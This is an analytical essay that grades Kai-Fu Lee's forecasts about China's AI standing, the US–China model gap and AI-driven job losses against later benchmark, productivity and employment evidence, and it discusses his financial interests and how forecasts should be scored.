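# Kai-Fu Lee's AI forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and how they have held up

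## Who Kai-Fu Lee is and how his forecasts can be scored

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist, investor and company founder who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s. Two of his books for general readers, *AI Superpowers* (2018) and *AI 2041* (2021), helped make him a regular source for journalists and conference organisers on how AI will affect China, jobs and daily life. In 2023 he founded the Beijing company 01.AI to build leading language models, which made him a competitor in the field he comments on. The deadlines for some of his forecasts have passed, but others are still years away.

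Lee first made his name in speech recognition. His Carnegie Mellon University thesis, *Large-vocabulary speaker-independent continuous speech recognition* (1988), presented SPHINX, a program that turned speech into text without first learning the speaker's voice or needing pauses between words. Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989) tested an improved version on a 997-word vocabulary in *The SPHINX speech recognition system*. It got 96% of words right when a grammar limited the next word to the equivalent of about 60 equally likely choices, and 82% without the grammar, when any of the 997 words could come next. Microsoft (1998) called his system the first of its kind in the world when it announced in July of that year that it had hired him.

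Lee spent six years at Apple, where he ended up running the group behind QuickTime and the PlainTalk speech software, and two at the computer maker Silicon Graphics before joining Microsoft. In November 1998 Microsoft put him in charge of its first research lab in Asia, in Beijing, which had five employees and a planned budget of about $80 million over six years (Microsoft, 1998). Under Lee the lab became China's most prestigious training ground for software engineers, according to a profile in The Wire China from around January 2025. He went back to Microsoft's headquarters in 2000 and returned to Beijing in 2005, when Google made him president of its Chinese operation (Google, 2005). Lee said in a 2018 lecture, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, that Google's market share in China rose from 9% to 24% during his tenure.

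In September 2009 Lee left Google and raised $115 million for an investment firm, now called Sinovation Ventures. His book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, argued that China would match the United States in AI. In 2019 he forecast that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. In 2021 he published *AI 2041*, written with the novelist Chen Qiufan, who had worked under him at Google China. Lee founded 01.AI in March 2023, and by November it had a $1 billion valuation and a first model, Yi-34B. Around the start of 2025 he gave up training the largest models. By July 2026 the company had stopped building models from scratch and was preparing to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026). Its public model service closed in September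 2026. In October it took hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions of* (2026). On December 2, 2026, Lee told a conference in Macau that his 40% forecast had been too low.

### Financial interests

Lee has invested in the markets he forecasts for as long as he has been writing about them. At the 2018 lecture he said that his firm, Sinovation Ventures, invested almost exclusively in China and that AI was its biggest area. Sinovation now reports ten funds, more than $3 billion under management and over 500 portfolio companies, and its biography of Lee lists him as chairman and chief executive. Its holdings have included the face recognition company Megvii and the self-driving company WeRide. The funds' investors include Chinese government bodies. The Wire China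 found that one of them, the Xiamen Municipal Finance Bureau, had put in roughly $68 million.

Lee's forecasts sometimes cover exactly what his firm, Sinovation, has invested in. In the lecture he said machines would do factory assembly, dishwashing and fruit picking on their own, and added that his firm had invested in a company for each. He also said that the world's most valuable face recognition company was Chinese. Sinovation had invested in Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, in 2013.

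Since 2023 his stake has been more direct. 01.AI now adapts Chinese models made by other companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and sells the result to businesses and governments, so people who hear him and conclude that Chinese models are good and that every company needs AI are more likely to become customers. *对话李开复* (宋, 2026), a Chinese-language interview with Lee, reports that he had met more than a hundred chief executives in a year. He also sits on Kazakhstan's AI development council while his company helps to build that country's AI systems. His reputation is at stake too. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that a man who has announced China as the AI superpower can hardly take it back.

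Lee's stake in AI does not make his forecasts false. He may well have invested because he already expected growth, and his work gives him information that outsiders lack. In *futurist predictions*, Luu graded the records of well-known futurists and a few technologists and found that the relatively accurate ones knew their field deeply, though Luu picked the accurate group from memory, which weakens the comparison. Lee also says things that don't serve his interests. In 2018 he said China was "substantially behind" in the underlying technology, and in November 2026 he conceded that doubts about China's capacity for breakthroughs were valid. Still, his interests are a reason to check his claims against evidence that doesn't come from him or his companies.

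### Basic terms

Nearly everything Lee has forecast since 2018 depends on deep learning, which is a way of training neural networks. A neural network is made of layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training program gives the network examples, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In 2018 Lee described deep learning as a tool that worked in one domain at a time, such as recognising faces or placing advertisements, and needed huge amounts of data and a clear numerical goal. He said similar ideas had existed when he wrote his thesis, but there was too little data to make them work.

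01.AI set out to build foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way. For a language model, the first and usually most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the network learns from very large amounts of text, typically by predicting the next word. Cheaper stages follow, including fine-tuning, which trains the pre-trained model a little further on material for a particular task. A company can therefore give up pre-training and still sell AI by fine-tuning a model that somebody else paid to pre-train, as 01.AI did. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date.

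Fine-tuning another company's model usually requires its weights, which are its trained parameters. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Lee usually calls such models "open source", though stricter definitions of that term also require releasing the code and information about the training data.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Bengio and colleagues require it to match or surpass people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Because of the word "almost", two people could disagree about whether the same machine qualifies, so a forecast about AGI needs its own definition before anyone can score it.

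### Four kinds of statement

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) write in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that a clear forecast needs a numerical probability and an event defined well enough for people to settle whether it occurred. Most real forecasts, they write, meet neither requirement. Lee tends to say "probably", or that he is "pretty confident", as he did in 2018 when he predicted that machines would not reach human intelligence within twenty years. Without numbers, nobody can check whether the things he calls probable happen as often as they should, though one can still check whether they happened.

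Whether a forecast can be scored depends on its wording. For example, a forecaster might write that "by the end of 2030, robots will deliver at least one in ten restaurant orders in Singapore." A count of orders would show on a known date whether that was right. If the same person said that "robots could soon transform food delivery in Asia," the forecast could never be proved wrong, because "soon" sets no deadline and "could" stays true even if nothing happens. The speaker could also cite a single pilot scheme as evidence that the transformation had begun.

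Lee has made both dated and undated forecasts, and it helps to separate them before judging any. A dated forecast gives an event and a deadline. In 2019, for example, he expected that in about five years, or around 2024, roughly half the world would mostly use American software and the other half mostly Chinese. His 2018 remark that a wave of Chinese innovation was coming is undated because it has no deadline. He also told the same audience that a driverless car slightly safer than people at launch would probably be 80% better five years later. That forecast is undated too, because he gave no date for the launch.

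A forecast with no date can come true but never fail, so counting the successes would bias the record in Lee's favour. It is fairer to leave such forecasts unscored unless the surrounding text gives a date.

Lee's estimates of the present are claims about how things stand when he speaks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Chinese companies are born to make money*, reported his November 2026 estimate that Chinese open-weight models were six to 12 months behind those of the biggest American companies. Test results from the same months are enough to check it, so there is no deadline to wait for. Getting the present right takes knowledge of the industry, but it is weak evidence that someone can forecast.

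Lee's promises about his own company need a separate column because he can help bring them about. He also has an incentive to sound optimistic. When he says that 01.AI will list in Hong Kong in 2027, he is raising money from people who would like that to be true. A missed promise may reflect poor execution or a bad market as much as poor foresight.

### Five verdicts

Each claim then gets one of five verdicts.

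| Verdict | When it applies | The delivery-robot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The event happened, as worded, by the deadline | Robots deliver 12% of orders in 2030 |
| Partly held | The claim had several checkable parts and only some came true | The forecaster had also promised a fee under one dollar, and the fee is three |
| Failed | The deadline passed and the event had not happened | Robots deliver 7% of orders in 2030 |
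| Open | The deadline has not come | Any date before the end of 2030 |
| Unscorable | The wording is too vague to test, or gives no deadline | "Robots could soon transform food delivery in Asia" |

For an estimate of the present, the deadline is the day Lee made it.

"Partly held" is the verdict most open to abuse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions. Luu traced that figure to an admirer who counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. When Luu checked the Wikipedia list the admirer had cited, he found an accuracy of 7%. Most of the gap comes from generous marking of the 115, but the extra category also raised the total. A verdict of "partly held" should therefore always be accompanied by a note of which part missed.

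A tally of verdicts also ignores how hard each forecast was. The economist Bryan Caplan scores 100% in Luu's survey, largely by betting against other people's rash predictions and keeping his own very conservative. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists the lack of any baseline among the reasons why we can learn so little from old forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Without a baseline, it is hard to know whether a correct forecast took insight or only extended the existing trend. The same study found that even a precise forecast can be hard to check when nobody collected the data. Lee's claims about jobs will probably have this problem, because no statistical office counts jobs lost to AI.

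### Original wording and later versions

A forecast must be judged by what the forecaster said at the time, and small differences in how those words are read can change whether it counts as correct. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) looked at how past futurists had done. A reader objected to the mark of "incorrect" on the novelist Robert Heinlein's 1949 forecast that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. A person orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right if he meant any human spaceflight, but wrong if he meant journeys that ordinary people could buy. We can only settle which he meant from his 1949 text, and it may not be clear enough.

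Revised forecasts are harder to score. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 the date had moved to 2029, so it had slipped 18 years in the 15 years between the two forecasts. If each new version replaced the old one, such a forecast could never fail. Revising is often sensible, since forecasters ought to update when they learn something, but each revision is a new claim with a new starting date and gets its own verdict.

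In December 2026, Lee said 40% was now "a very conservative estimate" because language models and the agents built on them had advanced faster than he predicted, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40% of*. His 2019 forecast can't be settled until 2034, and the new one says only that the share will be larger, without giving a figure or a new deadline. If Lee meant to keep the 2034 deadline and the share that year is 30%, both forecasts will be wrong, the newer one by more. The higher estimate isn't evidence for the original, since it is the same man's opinion seven years later. Ganglani's summary of the 2019 forecast also says AI "could displace" those jobs, which is a weaker claim than "will", so that forecast should be judged by Lee's own words from 2019.

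## Forecasts that China would match the United States in AI

### The age of implementation

Lee's 2018 case for China began with the claim that AI had seen one true breakthrough in 60 years, by which he meant deep learning. He made this claim in *The Four Waves of A.I* (Lee, 2018), an essay he adapted from *AI Superpowers*. He thought AGI would need dozens more breakthroughs, and that no one knew enough to say when they would come. In the meantime, the gains would go to whoever applied deep learning best. He called this a move from an era of discovery to an era of implementation, and compared it to the years when people were learning to use electricity for lighting, cooking and trains.

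Discovery had favoured the United States, which had the best researchers. Implementation needs a great deal of data but only competent engineers, according to Chandler's (2018) summary of the argument in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. China had more than 800 million internet users. They ran more of their daily lives through their phones than Americans did, so each produced richer data, and they seemed less worried about privacy. Brown (2021), in *The Four Waves Of AI*, repeats the book's figure that mobile payment spending in China exceeded that in the United States by 50 to 1.

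Lee also thought Chinese founders were tougher. He told a San Francisco audience in September 2018 that they worked from nine to nine, six or seven days a week, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). The Chinese government had also promised to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which brought in private money. SuperSummary quotes the book's full list of what an AI superpower needs: abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. The list omits computing power, although Lee says in the essay that deep learning needs a vast amount of it.

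Lee said that November that the race was over who could implement faster, "not who can invent better" (Barrett, 2018, *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*). His argument therefore only works if new research matters less than it used to, at least for a while.

### What drove progress after 2022

New research turned out to matter a lot. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It is debatable whether this was a breakthrough on the scale Lee had in mind. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the speed-up to April 2024, a few months before o1-preview, so reasoning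 models may not explain all of it.

China's data advantage did not carry over to language models. A payment app with hundreds of millions of users could keep supplying the labelled examples that the single-task systems of 2018 needed, but language models learn mostly from text, which American companies could collect at least as easily as Chinese ones.

Computing power became China's main weakness, especially after the United States restricted exports of the most advanced chips. In an October 2024 interview, Lee said that his competitors were training on 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while his company used 2,000 (TMTPost, *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart*, 2024).

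Funding also shifted toward American companies. In 2017 Chinese start-ups took nearly half of all AI funding and passed American ones for the first time, according to CB Insights data in The Wire China. By July 2026 American companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on developing more advanced AI, DW (2026) reported. Lee himself said in a November 2025 Bloomberg interview that any Chinese start-up was unlikely to be able to raise even a tenth of what OpenAI does (transcript in mvark, *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*). Chinese state support continued but did not close the gap. Investors with government ties joined more than 140 AI deals in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes.

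Around January 2025, the critics had a strong case. The Wire China cited estimates from the data company Glass.AI that China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about the same size as Britain's. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, called the forecast of Chinese leadership "premature". James Andrew Lewis, a think-tank analyst, told a story he acknowledged was apocryphal, in which a senior Chinese official calls Lee to ask why the Americans had come up with ChatGPT.

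The best answer to them came that same month, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that was cheaper than similar American ones. Stock markets around the world fell after the release. Later Chinese models included DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one ranking of text models and cost 40% less.

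These models support part of the 2018 argument. Once somebody has shown that a method works, capable engineers with less money can reproduce it within months, which is close to what Lee meant by implementation. But the models had little to do with payment data or shopping habits, and DeepSeek's success owed a good deal to research. In a March 2025 interview carried by The Standard, Lee credited the company with a new way of doing reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers). Some of the progress may also come from distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one). American officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, but nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped.

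### The four-wave forecast

Lee's most detailed forecast split AI into four waves, all already under way in 2018. Internet AI uses clicks and purchases to learn what to recommend. Business AI looks for patterns in records companies already hold, such as which borrowers repay their loans. Perception AI works with cameras, microphones and other sensors, and autonomous AI runs cars and robots. In *AI Superpowers*, he estimated China's and the United States' shares of each wave in 2018 and five years later. Brown lists most of the figures.

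| Wave | China–US, 2018 | China–US, five years on | A plausible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 50–50 | 60–40 | Use of apps that recommend content |
| Business | 10–90 | 30–70 | Company spending on AI software |
| Perception | 60–40 | 80–20 | Use of face recognition and similar systems |
| Autonomous | 10–90 | 50–50 | Robotaxi fleets |

The forecast cannot be scored as worded because Lee never said what these were shares of. They could be shares of revenue, users or technical quality, and the result may well depend on which measure is used.

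The measures in the table are still enough for a rough judgment, and by 2023 he had done fairly well. ByteDance's TikTok, which relies on recommendations, had become the world's most downloaded app. American companies still owned YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, so a slight Chinese lead is arguable at best. The American lead in business AI lasted, as he expected. China probably used face recognition more widely, although I know of no count precise enough to distinguish an 80–20 split from a 65–35 one.

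Lee's boldest forecast of the four was that a ninefold American lead in autonomous AI would vanish in five years. By 2023, Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China were both selling rides in driverless cars, so China had closed much of the gap, and calling the two countries even is at least defensible. Lee's own account had changed little by October 2025. VentureBeat reported that he still put the United States ahead in business software, and said that China used computer vision and speech recognition more widely and led in affordable robots.

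None of the waves in Lee's most detailed forecast covers generative models, which produce text, code and pictures and have drawn more money and attention than any other part of AI since 2022. The 2018 essay comes closest when it mentions future "super-smart assistants" with speech interfaces, which Lee classed under perception.

### Forecasts with dates

Lee also gave conflicting dates for China taking the overall lead. In September 2018 he said it would happen in five years, The Register reported. That forecast failed. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index, and the Glass.AI estimate suggests that China wasn't ahead commercially either.

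In a talk on the book at New York University, Lee predicted that China's sophistication in business AI could pass America's in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. The prediction can't be scored because "as few as" sets an earliest date but no deadline. If two years is treated as the deadline, it failed. It is also hard to reconcile with the book, in which Lee still gives the United States 70% of business AI after five years. Chandler read the book as predicting that China would overtake the United States within a decade. That forecast, which is in Chandler's words rather than Lee's, remains open until 2028.

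The 2019 forecast that the world would be split between American and Chinese software by around 2024 was clearly wrong. China has about 1.4 billion people, so for half the world to use mostly Chinese software, well over two billion people in other countries would have had to switch to it, and nothing like that happened. TikTok and the shopping apps Temu and Shein attracted huge audiences abroad, but mostly on phones running Google's or Apple's software. Lee was right that the two industries would separate, as export controls and investment bans have since shown, but he overestimated how much of the world would use Chinese software.

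### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2024 Lee has mostly talked about the model gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. He first gave a precise figure, five months, in October 2024, when 01.AI launched Yi-Lightning. On LMSYS, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, the model had scored above the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released five months earlier, in May 2024.

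Lee correctly calculated the time between the releases of GPT-4o in May and Yi-Lightning, but his comparison relies on one leaderboard, which measures the chat responses people prefer and is a weaker test of ability on hard problems. Yi-Lightning ranked only sixth on it. The comparison also omits o1-preview, which OpenAI had released a month before Yi-Lightning and which Lee himself said in TMTPost had changed the industry's thinking. Still, Lee was right to reject claims that China was ten or twenty years behind. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1-preview. He also declined to predict that the gap would shrink, given the difference in chips, and said that holding it at about six months would be a good result.

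Five months later, in March 2025, Lee was more optimistic. He told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind the United States but was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, The Standard reported. In November 2025 he put the gap at three to six months and said he had been giving that estimate for a year and a half, which the March interview contradicts.

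Epoch AI measures the gap for each day by taking the best Chinese model at the time and calculating how long ago the best American model was last at or below its level. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and was never less than four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The gap was therefore about seven months when Lee put it at three to six.

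The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar estimate with a different method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's method gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On the resulting scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

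DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI is part of the US government and has its own interest in the outcome, but its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because it chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used tasks that were not public. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that June model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months.

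After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The measured gap depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3 less than two months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary score for Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index accounts for how hard each benchmark is, which makes it the better guide to general ability.

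Both figures measure how long ago American models were at K3's level. Scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need nearly nine months to match today's best American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in July but ninth by mid-September, ABC News reported.

The most recent figures suggest a smaller gap than in earlier years. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, and nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026), an October report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, though that percentage can't be converted into months.

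| Date | Lee's estimate | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5 months | 14 months in May 2024 (Epoch AI) |
| March 2025 | 3 months in some core technologies | Never under 4 months overall, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) |
| November 2025 | 3 to 6 months | About 7 months (Epoch AI) |
| September 2026 | About 6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months in July (scaling01) |
| November 2026 | 6 to 12 months | At most 8 or 9 months, from the July figures |

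The lower half of Lee's latest range is plausible, but 12 months looks too long. In July, K3 matched the American frontier of February or early March. If no Chinese model had improved on K3 by mid-November, the gap would have grown to eight or nine months, and any better Chinese model would have made it smaller. Compared with the measurements, Lee understated the gap in 2025, and he may have been overstating it by late 2026.

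### Apps, business software and robots

In 2025 Lee began to forecast a different winner for each AI market rather than one winner overall. That January he predicted that 2025 would be the year of AI apps and that people would "see China shine again in apps", as The Wire China reported. DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's American download chart later that month, which supports his prediction, but "shine" is too vague to judge. By November he said only that there "may be" great Chinese consumer apps.

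Lee went further in an October 2025 talk that VentureBeat covered, saying that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would move much faster in consumer AI than Meta or YouTube because years of brutal competition had taught them what users want. This repeats his 2018 argument about entrepreneurs without the claim about data. He gave no deadline, so this forecast can't be scored either.

Lee expected the United States to lead in business software because Chinese companies aren't used to paying for subscriptions. The evidence so far supports this. Z.ai, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning billions. But Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, so they expect customers in China or abroad to start paying.

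Lee favoured China in robotics for its cheap manufacturing, its supply chains and its investors, who fund robotics more readily than American investors do. He called Unitree the world leader in affordable humanoid robots, and VentureBeat agreed that Unitree's machines cost a fraction of American equivalents. He also said that the race was "not over" and that the best research ideas might still come from the United States. A low price doesn't show that the robots can do useful work, and sales to factories and households would be a better test. Lee also has a financial stake in the outcome. In the November interview he said that Sinovation was betting on hardware, although he preferred small wearable devices to humanoids, which he thought overpriced.

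## Forecasts about jobs, machine abilities and life in 2041

### The job forecasts

Lee has made at least six forecasts about AI and jobs, which differ in size, region and deadline. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI "will probably replace 50% of human jobs". He later said this would take ten years, according to Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*. The forecast covers the whole world and has a deadline of 2027.

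Lee's 2018 book made a narrower claim, which SF Magazine quotes: within 15 years, AI "will technically be able to replace around 40-50% of jobs" in the United States. The forecast counts jobs that machines could do, whether or not anyone has replaced the workers. Lee expected actual job losses to be lower. Njoo, a reader who summarized the book in *AI Superpowers*, says Lee thought social friction would slow the losses.

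In a 2018 interview, Voices in AI's *Episode 74*, Lee said, "I'm not predicting a 50% unemployment." He said pensions, unions, regulation and loyalty between employers and staff would hold displacement back. He guessed that AI would displace 20 to 45% of jobs in 15 years, "or something like that".

The best-known version of Lee's jobs forecast comes from a CBS interview in January 2019. Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, reported Lee's belief that robots will replace 40% of the world's jobs, though the headline uses the weaker "could". In 2021 Lee told ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, that companies would replace 30 to 40% of jobs in the next 20 years.

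| Made in | Share of jobs | Claim | Region | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | AI will probably replace them | World | 2027 |
| 2018, book | 40–50% | Technically automatable | United States | 2033 |
| 2018, interview | 20–45% | Displaced | Not stated | 2033 |
| January 2019 | 40% | Replaced, or replaceable | World | 2034 |
| 2021 | 30–40% | Replaced | Not stated | 2041 |
| December 2026 | Over 40% | Displaced | World | No new date |

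Between 2017 and 2021, Lee lowered the pace of job losses he forecast. His 2017 forecast implies that 5% of jobs disappear each year, and his 2021 forecast implies less than 2%. Yet when an interviewer asked him in March 2024 whether the 2017 forecast still stood, he called it "uncannily accurate", Ma reports. He said that since generative AI arrived, everybody believed "that is the correct pace". This is evidence that opinion had moved toward his forecast, but not of how many jobs had disappeared.

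### Why he expected large losses

Byron Reese, who interviewed Lee on the 2018 podcast, put the main objections to him. An Oxford study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47% of jobs were at risk of automation, but Reese read the figure as referring to tasks within jobs. A later study that looked at whole jobs put the share at 9%. After cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, branches became cheaper to run, which led banks to hire more tellers.

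Lee replied that if machines do half the tasks in a job, employers will need fewer people to do the rest. He also thought that counting tasks missed the bigger threat from new companies that never hire for the old jobs. His firm had funded a Chinese app that lends about a thousand dollars within moments, without any loan officers. If such apps take over the market, loan officers at ordinary banks lose their jobs even though no machine has replaced them one by one.

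In October 2021 Lee said that replacing people was the main selling point of 80% of the AI companies that his firm, Sinovation, had invested in (Parsons, 2021, *Twenty Years From Now*). That is good evidence of what start-ups were trying to do, but start-ups often fail, and investors hear their most optimistic plans.

He told Reese that bank tellers would be "largely gone in ten years", a forecast that runs to 2028. He also said that within five years translation software would be good enough for the number of translators to start falling. The software did improve that much, but it is hard to say whether the number of translators had fallen by 2023, because many are freelancers whom employer surveys miss.

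### Displacement so far

About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, several million more than in 2017. For the 2017 forecast to come true there, employers would have to cut half of those jobs, or 80 million, by the end of 2027, which is more than six million a month from now on. By comparison, 24.9% of the workforce was unemployed in 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression.

Productivity is a better test than total employment because people who lose a job to a machine may find another. If half the workforce could now produce what all of it produced in 2017, output per hour would have doubled, which takes growth of about 7% a year for ten years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found growth of 2.1% over the latest year. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, concluded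 in December that mass job loss "has yet to materialize on any meaningful scale".

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Roughly 12 million Americans of that age have jobs. Even if all of them worked in the most exposed occupations, the shortfall would be under three million jobs.

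Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. In *Generative AI* (2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no drop in total headcount. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

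The 2017 forecast has another year to run, but it is almost certain to fail. The later forecasts have a better chance. Ganglani cites a September 2026 projection by the McKinsey Global Institute that the United States will lose roughly 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. The losses come to a little over a fifth of today's jobs, which is within the range Lee gave Reese but about half of the 40% he forecast. McKinsey also disagrees with Lee about new jobs, since he expected too few to appear in time.

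### What machines can already do

The forecast in the 2018 book looks much better. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while two other leading models scored about 21%.

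The index covers only projects that a freelancer can finish at a computer and hand over, so 41.3% is not the share of jobs that AI can do. The index leaves out physical work and much of what office employees do between finished pieces of work, such as dealing with colleagues and answering for mistakes.

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. If AI could do 41% of those, that would be roughly 15% of all jobs. Even if it could do all of them, that would fall short of Lee's 40%, so his forecast also depends on machines that can drive, cook or stack shelves. Robotaxis already do some of the driving. The forecast runs until 2033, and Lee has a good chance of being right.

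The index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months while employment barely changed. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in the lab "will suddenly put us all out of work". The frictions Lee listed in 2018 support the same conclusion. It is too early to say whether those frictions will limit displacement permanently or only delay it.

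### Office work before manual work

In March 2024 Lee said AI would probably eliminate white-collar jobs faster than blue-collar ones. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 he was advising people to consider manual trades because robots were "not yet nearly as capable as AI models". The evidence so far supports him, since language models have improved much faster than robots and the gap for young workers is in jobs exposed to those models. The claim can't be scored, however, because he gave no deadline.

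Lee also came to this view late. Njoo writes that the book predicted AI would hit both groups equally hard. Lee told Reese that his firm was investing to replace seven kinds of work, and only three of them were desk jobs. In 2021 he still expected AI and automation to "replace most blue-collar work" by 2041, while professionals would mostly gain a capable assistant (Lee (2021), in *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt from *AI 2041*). He had already made an exception for plumbers, telling Reese they were safer than assembly workers because every house is different.

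Caixin's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (2026) covers his latest forecasts for office work, made in July 2026. Lee said AI would reshape financial reporting and management in large companies within a year, and that companies that failed to adapt risked becoming obsolete within three. 01.AI sells to these companies. By contrast, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft's AI chief was the latest AI executive to retreat from remarks about automating white-collar work.

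### Creativity and compassion

In 2018 Lee said that AI could do neither creative work, by "scientists, storytellers, artists and so on", nor work that depends on compassion and trust. He said it would take all the jobs that needed little creativity, compassion or trust (interview quoted in WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?*). In 2021 he described the creative category as "creativity, strategic thinking, and analysis" (Lee's own summary of the book *AI 2041*).

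By December 2026 Lee had reversed part of this list. Ganglani reports that he now saw "pretty much left brain things" as the work most at risk, and that his examples were analysis, brainstorming and strategy. People who had followed his 2021 advice and retrained as analysts would have moved into work he now considered among the most at risk.

The claim about creative work has failed too. Generative models write stories and make pictures, and the Remote Labor Index includes design and animation projects. Science is a harder test, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof rested on a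 completely new construction. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

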